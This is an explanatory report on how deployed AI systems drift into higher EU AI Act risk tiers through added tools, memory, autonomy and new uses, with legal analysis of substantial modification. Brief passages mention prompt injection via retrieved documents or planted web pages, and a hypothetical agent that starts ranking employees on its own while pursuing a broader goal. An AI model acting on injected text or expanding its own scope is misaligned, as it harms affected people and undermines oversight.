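# How deployed AI systems drift into higher risk categories without reclassification

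## What a risk tier is and how a deployed system can end up in the wrong one

Laws and organisations that deal with AI commonly sort systems into risk tiers. A risk tier is a category that determines which tests a system must pass, what permissions it has, which of its actions need a person's approval, and how it must be monitored and documented. A program that searches office manuals may need little more than an entry in a register, while software that helps a bank decide who gets a loan may need bias tests, detailed logs and a trained person overseeing it.

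After an assessor has assigned AI systems to risk tiers, their owners connect them to more data, give them new abilities or find new uses for them, often without the tier being updated. Tier drift occurs when a deployed system comes to meet the criteria of a higher tier, or to carry that tier's risk, while its recorded tier stays the same.

### How a tier fixes the controls

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, define tiers as categories of expected harm used to decide in advance how a developer will respond to each level of risk. In their example, society might accept an 85% chance of a fairly trivial harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance. Few assessors have figures this precise, and Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, seem hard to quantify. Many tiers are therefore based on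 a description of what the system is for, who uses it and what it can access.

That description covers one version of the system, used for one purpose under particular conditions, which together make up the assessed baseline. The baseline determines the tier and the tier determines the controls, so the controls suit the system only while it resembles its baseline. Knowing which model a system uses is not enough to determine its tier. *The risk of an AI system*, a contribution to a European Commission forum, gives the example of one model in three jobs. A mistake wastes time when the model summarises internal notes, can shut someone out of work when it ranks job applicants, and can lose the company money when it triggers payments in a finance system.

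The best-known risk tiers are the four in the EU's AI Act, described on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. "Unacceptable risk" covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. "High risk" covers uses that can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams. It carries the heaviest duties of any permitted tier, including a conformity assessment, a check before release that the system meets the legal requirements. "Limited risk" systems have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. "Minimal or no risk" covers everything else, which the Act does not regulate. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses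 listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

Other organizations have their own tiers. Banks grade their models by how much depends on them, and many companies rate the software they buy on an internal scale. The leading AI developers set tiers by dangerous capability, such as how much a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Many of them published these frameworks after making commitments at the Seoul AI Summit in 2024.

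### One assistant, five changes

An invented example shows how a system can drift from its baseline. An engineering company gives its maintenance department an assistant that finds passages in technical manuals and quotes them in its answers. The assistant cannot change anything and keeps no memory between conversations. The assessor puts it in the lowest tier, with four controls: a test of how often it finds the right passage, access limited to the folder of manuals, a log of questions, and a rule that an engineer reads each answer before anyone acts on it. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for scoring AI agents, uses a ten-point impact scale on which pure retrieval of this kind scores 1 and write access to a trading system with no human confirmation scores 10.

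The first change is a new tool, meaning an outside function that a model can call, such as a search, a database query or a payment. The assistant had only a search tool. The engineers now want it to record faults in the maintenance database, so the IT team adds a tool that writes there, with a button for approving each entry. A wrong answer used to mislead one reader, who had the manual to hand, but a wrong entry stays in the database and other people plan repairs around it. An attacker could also exploit the new tool. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026), which proposes an inventory of what an AI agent has authority to do, points out that a system may treat text in a retrieved document as an instruction, and that a system with tools can turn the instruction into an action. The original accuracy test no longer fits, because it measured whether the assistant finds the right passage, not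 whether it alters the right record.

Next the team switches on memory, which lets the system keep information from one session and use it in later ones. The engineers no longer have to explain which site they work on. But one of them pastes in a confidential accident report, and weeks later a detail from it appears in a colleague's answer. The folder permission was meant to prevent such leaks, but it controls only which files the assistant may open, not what the assistant has retained. For persistent memory over sensitive data, Dutta and Moharir call for retention limits, redaction, access control and a log of what the system retrieves.

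After some months of clicking "approve", the head of department turns the button off for routine entries. This increases the assistant's autonomy, which is how much it does without a person approving each step. The assistant can now look up a fault, decide what it means and write the entry by itself. That makes it an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps with tools and little human involvement. The rule that an engineer reads everything first is still in the file, but it is no longer true for routine entries. On the five-point autonomy scale in *Recursive Governance*, the assistant has gone from level 1, where every action needs explicit approval, to about level 4, where people see only the exceptions.

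Real users behave in much the same way. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed millions of interactions with its agents. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, the analysis found that people with fewer than 50 sessions on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Some of that gap may exist because people who dislike handing over control stop using the product. Even so, an assessor who writes "the user approves each action" into a baseline should expect the statement to become less accurate over time.

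The fourth change connects the assistant to the payroll system so that maintenance staff can ask about their overtime. The assistant can now read salaries and bank details. If the connection also allows writing, the assistant can change what someone is paid without anyone's approval. The connection would have mattered much less for the version the assessor saw, which could neither write nor remember. The log of questions, set up for queries about pumps and valves, now fills with personal data that the people reading it have no reason to see.

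Finally, the training department starts using the assistant to check trainees' answers against the manuals, and counts the results towards promotion. The software hasn't changed, but a mistake can now keep a trainee from getting a better job, and the trainee never sees what the assistant said. The rule about reading the assistant's answers first was meant for readers who knew the machinery and could spot an error, which a training officer may not be able to do. Nobody has tested whether the assistant marks down correct answers written in clumsy English.

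### Where changes occur

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), sorts technical and organisational changes by layer. The first layer is the model itself, which a developer may retrain, compress or extend to images and sound. The second is the system around the model: its tools, data sources and standing instructions. The third is the safeguards, such as input and output filters. The fourth is the organisation, including who oversees the system and who is responsible for monitoring it after release.

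Other changes leave the technology as it was. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer that uses software to screen applicants for entry-level jobs begins using it for every vacancy. In another, the retailer's staff lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page, and the risk may shift even though no code or training data has changed.

The assistant's write tool, memory and payroll connection belong to the system layer. The approval step belongs to the organisation, and the training department's arrival is purely a change in use. None of the five changed the model, so a company that reopens an assessment only when the model changes would have missed them all.

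### Legal category and actual risk

A system's legal category can change while the danger it poses stays the same, and the reverse also happens. The AI Act's ninth banned practice covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as "nudification" apps do. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and moved these apps into the prohibited tier, though the harm they did had not changed. Marketing can also change a system's tier without any change to the software, because the legal test for most high-risk uses depends on the system's intended purpose. This is the use that the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system and puts its name on it) states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. In its non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission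 warns that a disclaimer will not keep a product out of the high-risk tier if the provider's overall presentation promotes high-risk uses.

CERRE illustrates the reverse case with an imaginary hospital that uses several linked AI systems from different vendors. One estimates, before an operation, how likely a patient is to suffer complications. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sounds its alarm sooner for those with a high estimate. The first vendor recalibrates its product on newer patients under a plan of changes declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The ward system now receives scores with a different meaning from those its makers tested it on, so its warnings may get worse. Patients may therefore be less safe, even though both systems remain high-risk and probably neither has changed enough to need a new assessment.

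Removing the approval button was arguably the most dangerous of the first three changes to the assistant, but it would not by itself change the assistant's risk category, because in the European Commission's reading human involvement has no effect on whether a purpose counts as high-risk. Human involvement can matter when a provider argues that a system on the high-risk list does only a minor preparatory task. The effect of the payroll connection is less clear. The draft guidelines count pay entitlements among the basic terms of work, and a system intended for decisions on those terms is high-risk even if a person formally decides but relies heavily on its output. Looking up last month's overtime would probably not make the assistant high-risk, but working out whether the overtime counts might.

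The training department's use comes closest to the high-risk tier. The Commission puts a system in that tier if it evaluates people's performance in training and the result affects appraisals or eligibility for higher grades. But classification depends on the purpose the provider stated, and the provider of the search assistant did not state that purpose. The company takes on the provider's duties if it has changed the stated purpose, but the legal tests for such a change are open to dispute.

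### Tier drift and model drift

Engineers already use "drift" in a different sense, to mean model drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when the data a system meets no longer resemble the data it learned from. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. The American property company Zillow bought houses at prices set by an algorithm that did not keep up with the market, lost $304 million and closed its house-buying business in November 2021. The grocery delivery service Instacart had a system for suggesting substitutes for missing products, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed what people bought.

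In both cases the world changed while the system kept doing the same job. Tier drift can happen without any loss of accuracy. The assistant might find the right passage as often as on its first day, or more often, and still be in the wrong tier because of what it can now do with the passage. The two kinds of drift can overlap, since a system that has become unreliable may carry the risk of a higher tier. But a dashboard that tracks accuracy will detect model drift while showing no warning for any of the assistant's five changes.

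### Why drift goes unnoticed

Each of the five changes was small and had a sensible reason. Different people made them: the IT team added the tool, a head of department turned off the approval step, and the training officers logged in. None of them knew about all the changes, and probably none of them thought their own change concerned the assessor. Dutta and Moharir find that an agent's authority is similarly spread across prompt templates, lists of tools, access rights, memory settings and approval rules. To test their inventory, they made 33 changes of this sort to the recorded descriptions of 13 open-source agents, and a simple comparison program found every one. The program compares only what someone has written down, so the result suggests that spotting drift is easy once a complete record exists, and that the hard part is getting each team to keep the record up to date. Their scores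 for how well an incident could be reconstructed afterwards were low throughout, and lowest for agents built around document retrieval, at 21 out of 100.

Vendors make some of the changes. A vendor may replace the model underneath a product with a newer version, and the customer may learn of it from a release note, if at all. Vendors can also change approval steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that, on several subscription plans, an automatic classifier would screen the agent's commands by default. The company argues that this is safer than the way people typically handle permission prompts, and reports that 62% of users had already bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The argument is plausible, though it comes from the seller. Even if it is right, a customer that has recorded developer approval of every command as a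 control now has a different control, through no action of its own.

A system's risk can rise even when nothing inside it changes. Caputo and colleagues note that a newly discovered way of getting round a model's refusals can raise the risk of every product already using that model. They want developers and regulators to reassess released systems when the threats or the capabilities change substantially, but this requires an earlier assessment to compare with. CERRE observes that general-purpose assistants often have none because no one ever examined them for a particular purpose.

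Continuous reassessment would be the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. Brecker and colleagues interviewed 26 engineers, auditors and researchers in 2022, before assistants with tools were common, and heard that the cost of the software made some uses of AI unprofitable. The software also tended to find deviations only after they had happened. The interviewees said many organisations preferred not to retrain their systems at all for fear of what might change, but this precaution would not have helped with the engineering company's assistant.

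## The EU AI Act's rules for systems that change after release

The training officers at the invented engineering company may have made their employer the provider of a high-risk system when they began using a manual-search assistant to check trainees' answers. Whether they did depends on how the EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk and which later changes matter legally. The rules for classification are fairly clear, but legislators took the tests for later changes from the law on physical products, and those tests are rather poorly suited to software that changes every month.

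### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Article 6(1) covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. It applies only if the provider intends the system to be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the relevant law requires an outside body to check the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed what counts as a safety component. It excludes software that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

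Because that proviso depends on what happens when the software fails, adding a new tool can change the tier of a system inside a regulated product. Suppose a hospital's patient monitor has a voice assistant that reads out the ward's schedule. A wrong answer would do little more than annoy a nurse. If the manufacturer later lets the assistant silence alarms, a misheard command could leave a patient unattended, and the assistant would probably become a safety component.

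Most office software, if it is high-risk, is high-risk under Article 6(2), which refers to the purposes listed in Annex III. These cover eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, border control and justice. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the listed purposes, whatever its technical design. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not define "agent". In the paper's survey of common agents, classification depends on the field an agent works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. An accounting agent that reads invoices and triggers payments is not high-risk unless it judges creditworthiness, while a program that ranks CVs is high-risk even if it has no tools.

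Under Annex III, giving a system more tools, memory or autonomy does not by itself move it into a higher risk category. If the engineering company's IT team had let its assistant pay invoices, the assistant's legal category would not have changed.

### The exceptions and who checks them

Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk tier even though they serve a listed purpose. The exceptions cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do a preparatory task. The law firm ADVANT Nctm cites examples from the European Commission's draft guidelines: sorting documents, rearranging information and supplying references to regulations, as long as the system does not assess the individual case. No exception applies if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal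 data to evaluate or predict things about them, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), many providers may find the exceptions narrower than they expect.

The profiling rule for Annex III systems is one way a new function can directly change a system's risk tier. A benefits office might buy software to sort incoming applications by document type, and the vendor can reasonably claim the exception for preparatory tasks. A year later, the vendor might add a feature that uses each applicant's history to estimate how likely they are to have understated their income. The software now profiles people, so the exception no longer applies, even though the same clerks still use it to process the same kind of applications.

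The vendor is best placed to notice the change because it built the feature and claimed the exception. Before release, it must document its reasoning for claiming the exception and register the system in an EU database. It must also show that reasoning to authorities on request. The July amendments kept the registration requirement but shortened the entry. Because the vendor writes the documentation before release, its file describes a sorting tool and will continue to do so until someone updates it.

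An authority that believes a vendor has wrongly used the exceptions to classify a system as non-high-risk can evaluate the system and order corrections under Article 80. CERRE observes that this procedure depends heavily on how well the vendor documented its original assessment. It therefore works much better for the benefits software, whose vendor considered the list and claimed an exception, than for the manual-search assistant, whose vendor never thought its product was on the list. An inspector would have no reasoning to review for the assistant and no database entry to help find it.

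Supervision of the biggest assistants is also split. Under the July amendments, the AI Office, a part of the Commission, has sole authority over providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, with some exceptions such as systems for critical infrastructure. National authorities still supervise most of those providers' customers. A national inspector who finds teachers grading with a popular chatbot can deal with the school, but has to ask the AI Office to investigate the chatbot's provider. The AI Office then has up to four months to tell the inspector's country whether it will use its powers.

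### Working through a change

CERRE identifies two situations in which a change brings new high-risk duties: a substantial modification of a system that is already high-risk, and a new purpose that makes an ordinary system high-risk. Anyone assessing a change therefore has to establish the system's existing tier first.

A hypothetical program that scores school essays is high-risk because scoring exams is on the Annex III list, so its vendor has carried out a conformity assessment. Outside biometrics, providers of Annex III systems make this assessment themselves, so the company deciding whether a later change is substantial is usually the one that would have to pay for a new assessment.

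Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which it was assessed. Planning comes first in practice, because a planned change needs no further analysis. If the vendor's assessment states that it will retrain the program every summer on that year's essays, and sets limits on how far the scores of any group of pupils may move, then retraining within those limits is not substantial. Article 43(4) applies the same idea to systems that go on learning while people use them. The provider must have determined the changes in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation, and CERRE adds that the system must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. (Medical device law has a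 more developed version of such plans.)

Providers can therefore choose how much change to plan for. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but avoids reassessments later. However, a plan can be too broad. One that allows for "improved performance through new data sources" would cover almost anything, and an authority could fairly ask whether the provider had foreseen the particular change or had only left room for it.

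The next step for an unplanned change is to check whether it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If the vendor lets the essay program search the web to check pupils' facts, unreliable pages could lower a correct essay's mark, and a pupil might plant a page for the program to find. Accuracy and robustness would need testing again, so the change is probably substantial. CERRE gives adding external tools and greater autonomy as an example of a change that can affect compliance. Such additions matter legally once a system is high-risk, even though they do not make it high-risk under Annex III.

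A change of purpose can count as a substantial modification even if the code stays the same. If a private college uses the essay scores to decide whom to admit, it has moved from one listed purpose (evaluating learning) to another (deciding access to education). CERRE thinks such a move can be assumed to be substantial. It is harder to judge when use expands within one listed purpose, say from one year group to the whole school, and CERRE would like the Commission to set a threshold.

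The college might also stop asking teachers to check the scores. Human oversight is one of the high-risk requirements, and the definition of intended purpose, as the European Commission quotes it, includes "the specific context and conditions of use". If the vendor's instructions made a teacher's check one of those conditions, dropping it arguably both affects compliance and modifies the purpose. The head of department at the engineering company also removed a human check by turning off the approval button, but this had no such effect because nobody had ever assessed the assistant against the requirements.

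### Who becomes responsible

The last step is to find out who made the change. If the vendor made a substantial modification, the result legally counts as a new system and the vendor must assess it again. If someone else made it, that person or company becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b). The private college would then take over a software developer's duties, including the conformity assessment, for a program it did not write and may not be able to inspect.

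The July amendments partly help a customer in this position. The original vendor stops being the provider of that system, but it must hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. The EU also made failure to cooperate punishable by a fine.

Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk, becomes its provider. CERRE considers the case clear when a company builds a recruiting tool on top of a licensed chat assistant, because the company has created a product with a purpose the Act lists as high-risk. It finds other cases much less clear. In one, university teachers use a general assistant to draft exam exercises and sample solutions, then grade students' answers by hand against those solutions. Nobody at the university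 decided to introduce an AI grading system, yet the assistant has some influence on the grades.

The training officers went further than these teachers, because their assistant itself compares the trainees' answers with the manuals. Whether they modified its intended purpose is open to interpretation. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider states, and the officers did not change the provider's instructions. The Act also has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the stated purpose. On a narrow reading, the officers misused the product without modifying its purpose, and the company would have become a provider only if it had reconfigured the assistant for grading or told staff to grade with it. On a wide reading, regular use for a listed purpose is enough to make the company a provider.

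The narrow reading leaves trainees without the protections of the high-risk tier as long as nobody writes the new use down. The wide reading could turn thousands of ordinary employers and schools into providers because of what some of their staff do with a chatbot, which CERRE considers disproportionate. CERRE has asked the Commission to address cases where a deployer's staff gradually come to use an assistant for high-risk purposes in their everyday work. The wide reading seems closer to the aim of protecting the people affected, but to be workable it would need a minimum threshold for how regular the use is or how much management knows about it.

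The original vendor is unlikely to notice when a customer modifies a system. CERRE finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the vendor about a modification, and a vendor that supplies thousands of customers through an online interface may see very little of what they do. A company could even become a provider without anyone there knowing it.

It can also be hard to tell when a change took place. Vendors often send a random share of users to a new version to compare it with the old one. CERRE notes that this could count either as development work, to which the Act does not apply, or as the deployment of a modified system, which could require a new assessment if the system is high-risk. The exemption for development work does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 provides a separate route for such tests of high-risk systems, which requires a test plan, registration and the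 informed consent of participants.

### The product test behind these rules

The idea of a substantial modification comes from EU product safety law, and the Commission explains it in its 2022 *Blue Guide*, a non-binding manual on product rules. CERRE lists the guide's three conditions for treating a changed product as a new one: its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen; and someone has made the changed product available or put it into service. A workshop that fits a bench saw with a faster motor and keeps using it could meet all three.

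For a new assessment under the guide, the manufacturer can keep the tests and documents for parts that the change did not affect. Software updates may count as maintenance, as long as they do not affect compliance. Both points make the rules easier on companies that update often, and weaken the complaint that every substantial modification requires repeating the whole assessment.

The test in the *Blue Guide* is based on hazard and risk, while the one in Article 3(23) is based on compliance and purpose. The difference is small for high-risk systems, because the requirements cover most of the relevant risks, but it is large for the maintenance assistant. When the IT team added the tool for writing to the fault database, it changed what the assistant did in a way the assessor had not foreseen, raised the level of risk and put the modified assistant into use. Under the *Blue Guide*, this looks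 like a new product. But Article 3(23) compares a change with the initial conformity assessment, which only high-risk systems need. The Act's best means of detecting that a system has changed beyond what was assessed is therefore available only for systems already in the high-risk tier.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may cover some of the remaining cases. It governs the security of products with digital elements, and its definition of substantial modification has the same structure as the AI Act's. CERRE reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance on the law, companies should ask whether an update creates new ways to attack the product or makes a known risk more likely or more damaging. Adding a write tool to an assistant that reads untrusted documents could well do both. If the Cyber Resilience Act covers the assistant, the supplier might have to reassess its security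 even though its AI Act tier stayed the same.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

The European Commission treats an AI system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission considers those high-risk uses part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough on its own, because any limits have to be clear, concrete and the same in all the provider's materials.

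A literal reading of this could put many general-purpose assistants in the high-risk tier from the day of their release. It also makes capabilities indirectly relevant to classification. If a vendor advertises an assistant for every task in an organisation and then connects it to student records, the connection makes a listed use more feasible. The connection alone does not change the tier, but combined with the advertising it might.

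A vendor's marketing also affects who counts as the provider. If broad advertising has already made an assistant high-risk, a college that uses it to grade essays has not changed the assistant's purpose, and the vendor remains the provider. If the vendor has clearly excluded grading, the college may become the provider under Article 25(1)(c). The vendor then also has no duty to hand over documents and give access, because that duty does not apply where a vendor has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. CERRE asks where such exclusions should appear and whether vendors must back them with technical safeguards. It also notes that a vendor whose system becomes a component of someone else's high-risk system may still owe assistance under Article 25(4), which has no similar exemption.

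Human involvement does not lower the tier either, so an essay scorer would stay in it even if a teacher signed off on the scores. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Regulators would judge the linked systems as a whole. If a college had one agent summarise essays, a second compare the summaries and a third turn the comparison into marks, it could not avoid the high-risk tier by arguing that no single agent evaluates anyone.

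That approach helps determine the risk tier, but not who has to comply when the parts come from different companies. In CERRE's hospital example, an update to one vendor's risk scores disrupted another vendor's ward alarms. All the systems were already high-risk, but it was still unclear which company, if any, had modified which system.

Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. No final text had been found by early December. The Commission has also announced separate guidelines on Article 25, and *Article 96*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires it to produce guidelines on substantial modification. Neither set seems to have appeared yet. For now, companies have very little official help in deciding whether a changed product is high-risk, although the draft covers new products in detail.

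### The new dates and the reward for leaving a system alone

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in Annex I products. Regulation 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union gave late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as its main reasons. European Parliament Research records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The standards bodies published the first of the high-risk standards, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others that month.

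Under Article 111(2), the high-risk duties apply to a system released before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. Under the July amendments, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date may keep selling units of the same type and model without extra duties or certificates, as long as the design stays the same.

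Suppose two companies make equivalent credit-scoring systems for private banks, and one sells its first copy in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. The second company must meet all the high-risk requirements from the start. The first can sell its product for years without meeting them, until it changes the design significantly. This gives the first company a reason to release early, to avoid redesigning the system even if a redesign would make the scores fairer, and to describe any changes it does make as maintenance.

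The exemption may also be hard to enforce. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a substantial modification is a departure from the initial conformity assessment, and an exempt older system never needed that assessment. A regulator would have to reconstruct the system's December 2027 design from whatever records the vendor had kept. For software updated weekly, even which version counts as the "type and model" could be disputed.

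Changes on the customer's side may not end the exemption. For example, if a bank stops having its staff review refused applications, the risk to applicants rises, but the design of the scoring system stays the same. If somebody turns an ordinary older product to a listed purpose after the date, the new provider probably cannot rely on the exemption, because the product was not a high-risk system when the date passed.

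These incentives come from a rule with a sensible aim. Without a rule of this kind, providers would have to reassess every high-risk product on the market at once, with most of the standards still unfinished. A time limit for private customers, like the one for public authorities, would have reduced the incentive to leave products unchanged.

### Agents that change while they run

All these tests assume that somebody makes a change on a particular day, but an AI agent may change without that. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions adaptiveness after deployment, and Nannini and colleagues take this to include an agent's accumulated memory, what it learns from its instructions and conversations, and its adjustments to feedback. An agent may therefore handle the same request differently in June than it did in January, even though its developer has released no new version.

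Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable changes in behaviour cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. This is plausible given Article 43(4), under which a system that keeps learning avoids a new conformity assessment only if its provider determined the changes beforehand. A provider that cannot trace changes in its agent's behaviour cannot show that they stayed within the plan. It also cannot tell whether accuracy and human oversight still meet the standard it declared, or whether its own software, the customer's data or a user's input caused the changes.

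The conclusion applies to a limited group of systems. An agent with a restricted memory, complete logs and regular tests against fixed tasks might comply. An agent whose behaviour changes might also comply if its provider can trace the changes and has set limits for them. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so no provider is breaking them today. Agents outside the high-risk tier may change just as untraceably, and none of these requirements apply to them, which is more worrying for tier drift. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An inventory would also help with agents outside the high-risk tier, although the high-risk rules do not require their providers to make one.

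CERRE is mainly concerned about the opposite problem, that regulators will apply the rules to too many changes. Developers update AI systems constantly, and CERRE argues that providers will put off improvements if ordinary updates trigger fresh assessments. It wants routine changes to stay outside the rules on substantial modification as a general principle, and points out that providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release in any case. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on planning that monitoring. CERRE's research series had support or input from member companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which stand to gain from a lenient reading. The argument is still a good one, because a vendor that has to repeat an assessment for every correction will probably make fewer corrections, and some of those it leaves out will be security fixes.

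A regulator could combine the two positions by accepting CERRE's principle while refusing to accept untraceable change in a high-risk system. A routine update has a date, a version number and a developer who can run the same tests before and after it. An exemption for such updates would not cover an agent whose behaviour changes without a release.

When a vendor replaces a system's underlying model, it knows exactly when it made the switch, but the new model may respond differently in thousands of situations that no test covers. CERRE thinks that if the new model significantly affects accuracy, whether the replacement is a "substantial modification" depends on whether the original conformity assessment anticipated it. That is a reasonable reading of Article 3(23), but it gives vendors a reason to write assessments that anticipate model replacements in general terms, before anyone knows what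 the next model will be like.

Agents can also enter a high-risk area on their own. CERRE describes a general-purpose agent with access to all of an organisation's systems that does work covered by a listed purpose while pursuing a wider goal. For instance, an agent told to cut training costs might start ranking employees by their test results. It is hard to say who modified the intended purpose, since this use was neither advertised by a vendor nor chosen by a manager. CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such cases and asks the Commission to clarify how the agent's provider and the organisation running it should share responsibility.

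Risk can also build up gradually through updates that are each harmless on their own. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates has amounted to a substantial modification, though it warns that the benefit would have to justify the extra compliance work.

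## An office assistant that comes to be used in hiring

Risk can also rise without any update, when people find a new use for software they already have. In a hypothetical case from CERRE, a company licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees, including those in human resources (HR). The HR staff still screen and rank job candidates themselves, but they may use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. CERRE finds it unclear whether this use makes the company the provider of a high-risk system.

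CERRE's case ends with the comparisons. In a hypothetical continuation, a recruiter asks the assistant to rank applicants, the IT team connects it to the applicant database, and eventually an agent sends the rejections.

Point 4(a) of Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk purposes, covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission asks whether the system affects the substance of the recruitment process. A candidate's use of an assistant to tailor a CV falls outside point 4(a) because the employer has no control over that use. The draft gives many examples of recruiters' tools, but none is a general assistant.

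If the vendor has clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, the employer becomes the provider only if it has changed the assistant's intended purpose to a high-risk one. Without that exclusion, the Commission would probably treat the vendor as the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

### From summaries to rejections

A recruiter with 200 applications for a sales job pastes the CVs into the office assistant and asks for a five-line summary of each. This counts as analysing applications, but an exception probably applies. The European Commission exempts a system that recognises information in CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search. It also accepts that purely descriptive analysis, such as sorting degrees into standard categories, can be a preparatory task. If the exception applies, the employer would remain an ordinary deployer.

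That answer is fairly safe if the summary only extracts facts. But a five-line summary of a three-page CV has to leave something out, and the Commission does not accept sorting material into "useful" and "less useful" as a narrow procedural task. If the assistant leaves out a voluntary post, the recruiter may never learn of it. The wording of the request also matters, because a recruiter who asks for a person's strengths and weaknesses as a salesperson, instead of their jobs and dates, is asking for an evaluation.

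Next the recruiter asks for a table with one row per candidate. If the columns show degrees, languages and years of experience, the table is still close to the exempt database. Adding a column headed "fit with the job description" would probably make the use high-risk, because the European Commission puts tools that assess a profile against the selection criteria in that tier. Using only factual criteria may not avoid this. In one of the draft's examples, recruiters at an agency enter requirements such as years of experience, and a tool searches job boards and the agency's own CVs for people who meet them. The tool is high-risk because it produces the shortlist, even though the recruiters chose the criteria. An assistant that leaves everyone with less than three years' experience out of the table does much the same. Comparing candidates is therefore the step with the least certain classification,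 and two recruiters in one office could be using the assistant in different risk tiers.

Ranking candidates is a much clearer case of high-risk use. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a tool that names the "top 5 candidates" or labels people "high fit" and "low fit", even though recruiters can override its output. The output doesn't have to decide who gets the job, as long as it appreciably influences the decision. The exceptions are unlikely to apply, because predicting how well someone would do a job is profiling.

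The provider is harder to identify. CERRE contrasts the office assistant with a recruiting tool that a company builds on the same kind of licensed system. The tool puts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company that built it is clearly a provider. A recruiter gets the same result by pasting the same material into a chat window. If the head of HR then circulates that prompt to all staff, the recruiter's employer is in much the same position as the toolmaker and has probably become a provider. If one recruiter tries it once, an authority might regard it as misuse of the vendor's product.

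Connecting the assistant to the applicant database does not by itself bring it under point 4, and searching and indexing are standard examples of preparatory tasks. But the recruiter no longer has to paste anything in, and can ask which of last year's applicants would suit a new job. The assistant then does the same work as the agency's tool. The European Commission counts searching databases for candidates as recruitment even before a formal procedure opens, so the system can affect people who do not know they are under consideration.

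Connecting the assistant to recruitment software also makes it harder for the company to argue that nobody chose the new use, since someone in HR had to ask for the connection and the IT team had to set it up. But if the vendor sells a ready-made connection, its exclusion of hiring may no longer count, and responsibility may move back to the vendor.

How the law classifies an agent that sends rejections depends on what the agent does before it writes them. The European Commission exempts systems that acknowledge applications by email or schedule interviews, since they have no influence on who gets the job, but it gives no example of a rejection email. If a recruiter has already decided whom to reject and the agent only fills in the names, the task looks just as procedural. If the agent reads the applications and decides who falls short, it is filtering them, and point 4(a) clearly applies.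 Having a separate agent send the emails would not change this, since regulators would judge the linked agents as a whole.

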